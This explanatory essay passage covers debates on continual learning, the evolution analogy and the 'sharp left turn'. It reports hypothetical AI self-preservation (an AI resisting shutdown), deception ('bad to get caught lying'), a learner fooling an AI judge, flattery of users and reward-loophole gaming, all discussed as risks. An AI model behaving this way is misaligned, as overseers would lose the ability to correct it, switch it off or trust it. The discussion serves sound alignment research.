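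He bases this on how these models compute. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it makes a forward pass, in which information moves up through the layers of the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can depend on one another within a pass. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through all of these ideas in a single pass to write one useful token, and it would begin the next pass with the same weights.

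A commenter replied that writing removes the limit. Once the model has written a token, the bottom layer can read it on the next pass, so a conclusion from the top of the network gets back to the bottom. With *L* layers and *T* tokens, the longest possible chain of steps grows from *L* to about

$$T \times L$$

which for 96 layers and 10,000 tokens of notes is 960,000. The model also keeps cached activations from the tokens it has already processed. The commenter argued that these can serve much the same purpose as updated weights. A good explanation of a matrix would leave a rich representation in the early layers, and later passes could look it up.

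Byrnes answered that the notes only add to the textbook. The model reads them "with fresh eyes" at each pass, and he did not believe that any text could explain eigenvectors to it in one pass. Another participant pointed out that the early layers can read only the shallow part of the cache. Deeper results can reach those layers only through the written tokens, which carry little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits.

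The first commenter accepted the bottleneck and agreed that the models of the time would fail the test. But they thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, notice when one failed, and try another. They also doubted that automating AI research would take as much new understanding as inventing linear algebra did.

Byrnes is right that writing notes doesn't change a network's weights. But his conclusion needs the stronger premise that useful progress on a new subject can't be divided into steps small enough for the network to complete each in one pass. He grants that a model could in principle work through any computation in small steps, as someone can follow a recipe without understanding it, but he considers this unrealistic. Only an experiment could settle that, and in March he said nobody had run it.

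### Notes against weight changes

Byrnes cited as indirect evidence that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests that models depend heavily on concepts from their training. Models also do worse in unusual private codebases, whose many complications don't appear on the internet.

A commenter suggested that a model does a shallow kind of learning when it finds its way around unfamiliar code in software tasks that take a person eight hours. Byrnes disagreed, saying that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. If so, an agent that keeps notes through a long task provides little evidence about whether an AGI must keep changing its weights, because its success may come from old knowledge.

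Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared the two approaches more directly. They took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through a series of stages and tested it after each one on current, earlier and later material. Two of their eight methods, GEPA and ACE, left the weights unchanged. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a written playbook of advice. The other six changed some or all of the weights or added small trained components.

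In one test, the model had to learn to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. GEPA raised its financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only a method called SDFT, which changes the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The methods ranked differently when the model had to learn facts that Wikipedia had recently revised. GEPA learned the most new facts but lost some accuracy on old ones. SDFT did worse, and its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A form of reinforcement learning that also changes the weights handled the revisions better, but it did badly when the reward signal was noisy.

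Written notes did help agents. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5% on chains of three connected tasks in a copy of Gmail. But Harrington and colleagues conclude that written methods alone are insufficient in most of the conditions they tested. This favours Byrnes, but only modestly, because they ran the main comparisons with the model's reasoning mode off, so it could not write out the long chains of thought that his critics rely on. The model was also far smaller than the leading ones.

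According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article on the state of the field in early 2026, companies freeze a model's weights when they release it. The main technical obstacle to changing them afterwards is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A common workaround, LoRA, adds a small set of trainable weights to the frozen model, but it works poorly for large new skills. Google's Titans design puts a small memory network beside a frozen core and updates that network whenever something surprising happens. Another Google design, Nested Learning, has fast layers that change immediately and slow ones that hold steady. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and its lead developer doubted that it was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said it probably just made the model forget a little less.

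Some researchers no longer treat weight updates as essential to continual learning. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026) groups weight updates with memory systems, skill libraries and evolving prompts, and examines when a capability changes in each, where the system stores it and how it gets there. Byrnes would count few of these as what he calls real continual learning. His standard is what a person gains from twenty years in a new career, and he thinks no system of notes could give that to a fifteen-year-old.

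### The proofs of autumn 2026

Byrnes also remarked in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frames. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

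One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are very hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years and is married to Aaronson. She complained about the writing and the irrelevant citations, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively. It was neither of the codes that specialists would have expected. The release also contained a faster matrix multiplication method that took a completely different approach from earlier ones.

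Other results look more like skilled recombination. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had never ruled them out. Leech and colleagues say that the paper contains a new sieve, but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

Moshkovitz's new code is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's remark, because the model invented a concept and then reasoned with it through a long argument. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the proofs, so it is less clear whether the code is a *useful* frame. Some of the results also build on one another, forming a low tower of new ideas. The proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which concerns whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

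Moshkovitz accidentally ran a small version of Byrnes's test on the day of the release, when she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state what one component of the new proof achieved. Astra combined statements from across the paper into reasonable claims. It almost certainly hadn't learned the new construction in training, so it had to work it out from the context window. But it had already learned the surrounding field, whereas Byrnes's model would not have learned any linear algebra.

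OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* does not mention whether the model that found the proofs changed its weights as it worked. The announcement puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing effort, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. People use ordinary models with frozen weights in the same way, so this model's weights were more likely frozen too. If so, a fixed network did original research in a few hours by writing to itself, which considerably strengthens Shah's side of the argument. It would not follow that the network could keep this up for the equivalent of a century, the timescale on which Byrnes thinks the difference would be clearest.

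The November proofs raise the same question on a larger scale. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Days later, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

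It is not public whether these models changed their weights either. 17.4 million lines is far more than would fit in the context windows of one or two million tokens that several companies offered early in the year. If the weights stayed fixed, the models must have kept most of the work in files or divided it among many agents, and so relied on the kind of external memory that Shah had proposed and Byrnes thought inadequate. Much of a formal proof is routine, however, so its length doesn't measure new understanding.

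## What the argument means for inner alignment and the sharp left turn

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expected inner alignment problems on either route to AGI. The evolutionary analogy locates the problem in a mismatch between genetic fitness and what people want, while his locates it in a mismatch between the rewards from the brain's steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem, and what the neocortex learns to want. As an example of the second mismatch, Byrnes remarks in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that he doesn't want to take cocaine right now, however rewarding it would be. An engineer who writes a reward function for a learning AI faces this same mismatch, even though natural selection isn't involved.

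### Evidence from human learning

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, built on Byrnes's post in 2022. He argued that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through a learning process and a set of reward circuits that produce a person's values in response to their surroundings. Someone who understood the learning process, the reward circuits and the surroundings would learn nothing more about those values from the history of the species. Human learning also provides billions of examples that researchers can study today, whereas the human species evolved only once. When predicting what an AI will value, Pope gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and 4% to evolution, though he later shifted much of that weight to experiments in machine learning.

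He also argued that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so no one could value it more than anyone else did, and selection works only on differences. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value.

Pope thought that people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without them, and he didn't expect great power to change that. But people don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. Measured against the reward system, this refusal is an inner alignment failure, but it is good for other people.

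Evolution still shows that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. Shah defended this modest use of the analogy in 2021, and Byrnes accepts evolution as an existence proof. He objects when people use it to predict how a specific learning algorithm will behave. One example can show that a mismatch is possible, but not how common or harmful such mismatches are.

### Soares's sharp left turn

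Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, drew a much stronger lesson in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will turn out to be shallow at the same moment. He calls this the sharp left turn, and his central analogy for it is inclusive genetic fitness. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genes. Humans can, but they invented condoms and did not start eating for the sake of their genes.

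Soares also explains why he expects abilities and alignment to separate. Accurate thinking is useful whatever one wants, and many kinds of training teach it, so minds that improve enough tend to acquire it. Nothing comparable pushes their goals towards the ones their makers prefer. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI to let its operators switch it off and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the sharp left turn, the AI still judges bad situations realistically, because doing so helps with any goal, but it starts to resist being switched off, because staying on helps with almost any goal too.

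This reasoning could hold without evolution, but Soares's one real example is human history, in which humans abruptly outdid other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably doubt it until it is too late, because he thinks they have already seen most of the evidence that could warn them.

### Pope's explanation of the human leap

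Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explained the human leap differently. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them, and only changes in their genes reach later generations. Humans pass on some of their learning through culture. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9$$

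updates in the time that evolution takes to make one. Suppose that culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns. It still advances

$$\frac{1.26 \times 10^9}{10^4} \approx 1.3 \times 10^5$$

or roughly 100,000 times faster than the genes.

The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one round of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, though the two have no obvious common unit. Even if the result were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times faster, so the explanation doesn't depend on the exact figure.

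Pope sees no such bottleneck in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into the training run itself, rather than letting a model learn for a billion steps, deleting it, making one small change and starting again. So there is no vast amount of wasted learning for a new technique to recover. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but with so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would make comparatively little difference.

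Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn almost nothing from the explosions. He also rejects the condom example. Modern people are new brains that learned in a different environment, not ancestral brains moved into one after training, so they don't show how a single trained system behaves when its circumstances change.

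Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AIs might begin to do most AI research, or might seek out training data that give them new skills, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to leave room for experiments. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability to judge the effect of AI-driven research, and expected no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. He thinks AIs that choose their own data are riskier, because a model's values depend far more on its data than on the details of its design.

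### The replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought both of these routes looked very much like culture. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he compared AIs that improve AI training to humans who work out how to teach other humans. If AIs could do the work of human researchers at machine speed and in many copies, he saw no reason why progress wouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude. He found little reassurance in the list of compatible techniques, because they all applied to models of similar ability and he expected the failures to come with much greater ability.

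Mowshowitz also imagined a different past, in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argued that anyone would take that as a good sign for AI, so the actual past must count as a bad sign.

Pope answered with Bayes' rule. Let *G* be the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, and let *H* be the human one. Learning of *H* multiplies the odds of *G* by

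$$\frac{P(H \mid G)}{P(H \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Soares's argument requires the denominator of the likelihood ratio to be close to 0. Pope puts it close to 1 because he thinks culture would have produced the human leap anyway. The ratio is then about 1, and the odds stay the same. Pope also considers Mowshowitz's alternative past nearly impossible, and he points out that a sharp left turn combines a sudden gain in generality with a breakdown of alignment, so rapid progress alone doesn't amount to one.

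Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). If he is right, Pope can't be sure that the probability in the ratio's denominator is 1, but moderate doubt makes little difference. Someone who puts that probability at 0.8 gets a ratio of at most 1.25, enough to raise a 20% belief in *G* to about 24%. Pope's case against using human history as strong evidence therefore holds up well. Mowshowitz's point about AI researchers also holds up, because it concerns what such systems could do and doesn't depend on evolution.

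### Byrnes's story of Ev

In 2025, Byrnes agreed with Pope that we can't learn much about AI training from evolution because the two are too different. But he thought Pope had left out most of what makes human progress possible. People generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that hold up, and keep building on those without limit. Pope had discussed only generating ideas and passing them on, which language models already do well.

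Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. They can tell whether ideas make sense, and this judgment improves with practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could also improve without new data, because a chess simulator determined who had won. The proof checker Lean can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for law, military strategy or business.

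For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the arrival of AI that can do all three things by itself in any field. It might take a couple of years. It is different from AIs designing better AIs, since people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains.

To explore the argument's implications, Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar that grows with hunger. She tests them in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design, and leaves them alone until 2025.

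| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers who build an AGI |
| Learning within a human lifetime | The AGI's training |
| Adults, who never stop learning | Trained AGIs, which never stop learning either |
| 100,000 years of history without Ev | AGIs that work things out and act without detailed human understanding and approval |
| Modern desires that Ev could hardly have foreseen | Desires in AGIs that their programmers could hardly have foreseen |

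When Ev returns, people still like sugar and avoid injury. But some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky, some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them, and some satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Nobody offers their life savings to be a sperm donor. Although Ev designed the drives and the learning algorithm in full detail, people surprise her because they kept inventing things that didn't exist when she tested them. Byrnes concludes that programmers should expect surprises from an AGI even if they choose its rewards carefully.

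Pope had already objected to rescuing the analogy by comparing programmers to evolution, because programmers make choices for quite different reasons. Ev avoids part of this objection because she is a designer and the facts in her story come from human learning, which Pope himself considers better evidence. But how much would surprise her depends on how clever the reader imagines her to be. Byrnes hopes that programmers will do better, but he expects at least some of them to be very careless about the drives they install.

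### Supervision, detail and children

Byrnes considers it important that programmers can supervise their AIs, whereas Ev spent 100,000 years on Mount Olympus. He doubts that testing before release can give much confidence, since he has seen plenty of human behaviour and still has little idea what humanity will do in the far future. Supervision during use is more promising. He agrees that this kind of problem would disappear if human supervisors always shared an AI's concepts and abilities and continually realigned it. But he doubts that assumption for an AI that develops its own ideas. Such an AI would have to explain its ideas to its supervisors, and what it chose to mention and how it framed it could determine what they approved.

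This difficulty is behind Byrnes's claim, in chapter 8 of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, that continual learning is bad for safety but essential for capability. Developers can test a frozen model and release exactly what they tested, but a model that keeps learning may have different goals a year later. Yet Byrnes argues that an AI that couldn't learn this way could not run a company, because a chief executive keeps meeting problems that nobody predicted.

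A commenter also pointed out that Ev specified only some crude desires, while developers train language models on millions of personal anecdotes, court judgments and works of philosophy, and can add a written description of how the model should behave. Pope and Beren Millidge, another researcher, are optimistic for the related reason that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to actions no human had thought of.

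Byrnes replied that the question is whether these preferences would survive wave after wave of new ideas and options, and that we can't tell from today's models because they have not been through the sharp left turn. That is fair, but it also means that their behaviour, good or bad, is weak evidence. He also concedes that developers might make a concept the AI has already learned into its goal, which Ev never tried, and says history offers no precedent for that case.

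Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace question whether Ev should be unhappy. As Byrnes summarises their arguments, humans have not gone extinct, most people still want children, and their descendants may colonise the universe. However, most countries have birth rates well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep their populations steady. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her any goal that fits her design. If people replaced DNA with a cancer-proof molecule, she might be pleased or horrified. He insists only that she would be surprised. This conclusion is easier to defend but weaker, because a surprise can be harmless.

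### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares gave evolution a central place again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, starts with squirrels, which hoard nuts without planning for winter because natural selection found a simple instinct more easily than it found a squirrel that understood reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent likewise finds whatever most easily improves the score, and that this is how chatbots came to flatter their users. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos.

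Yudkowsky and Soares write that the people developing modern AI play the part of natural selection, not of an engineer. Byrnes's comparison is the reverse, with engineers taking evolution's place. They disagree partly because Byrnes stresses the learning algorithm, which engineers write and understand, while Yudkowsky and Soares focus on what the algorithm has learned. Byrnes agrees that engineers can't read what it has learned.

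*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post criticising the book's use of evolution, accepts that a selection process can produce a mind with other goals. But evolution shapes brains only through the genome, and it may be impossible to write a genome that makes every adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever their upbringing. If so, evolution's failure is very weak evidence about training a network's weights. The fair parallel would be trying to give an AI good goals by choosing only its architecture and a few settings, which, according to the post, nobody is trying to do. The post also argues that analogies are out of date now that people can study real AIs, just as one would estimate casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war using evidence from that war rather than the average for all wars.

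This is a serious objection to the book's argument about systems trained by gradient descent. It is less damaging to Byrnes's argument, because programmers on his route to AGI do something much closer to specifying a genome.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replaces the comparison to natural selection with one to breeding, in which someone chooses the traits. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had earlier suggested that if careful people bred humans for friendliness, this would plausibly keep working until the humans' abilities were far beyond those of people today. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables and vague theory instead of evidence.

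In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) reaches a conclusion about artificial superintelligence (ASI) as bleak as the book's, but by a different argument. He thinks an AI has only two practical ways to find actions that achieve impressive things. One is to imitate people, which he says gives language models nearly all their ability. The other, which he calls consequentialism, is to search for actions that bring about a desired result. Imitating people does not make an AI ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless. But a search that maximises an objective can turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes believes that only consequentialism can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so he expects ASI to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. He notes that evolution did this for humans by giving them social instincts.

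In the comments, he imagined millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world. To match the progress of human civilization, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argued, errors would accumulate, so they would have to select ideas by whether they achieved results. Over the centuries, this new learning would far outweigh what the models had absorbed from human writing, including their niceness.

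One commenter, who thought such AIs would more likely than not stay nice, suggested repeating their character training as they learned. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which can reinforce those values. Byrnes answered that character training works because, in human writing, honest behaviour usually follows a promise to be honest. The further a model drifts from that writing, the less reason there is to expect the training to work. Developers could instead have an unchanging AI judge the model's behaviour, but he expected a powerful learner to find ways to fool it.

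Byrnes's practical evidence for ruthlessness comes from older reinforcement learning agents, which often found loopholes in their objectives. Those agents show what an unrestrained search for reward can do. But they generally didn't start by learning from human writing, so we can't use them to tell how long values learned from people would last in an AI that kept learning for centuries.
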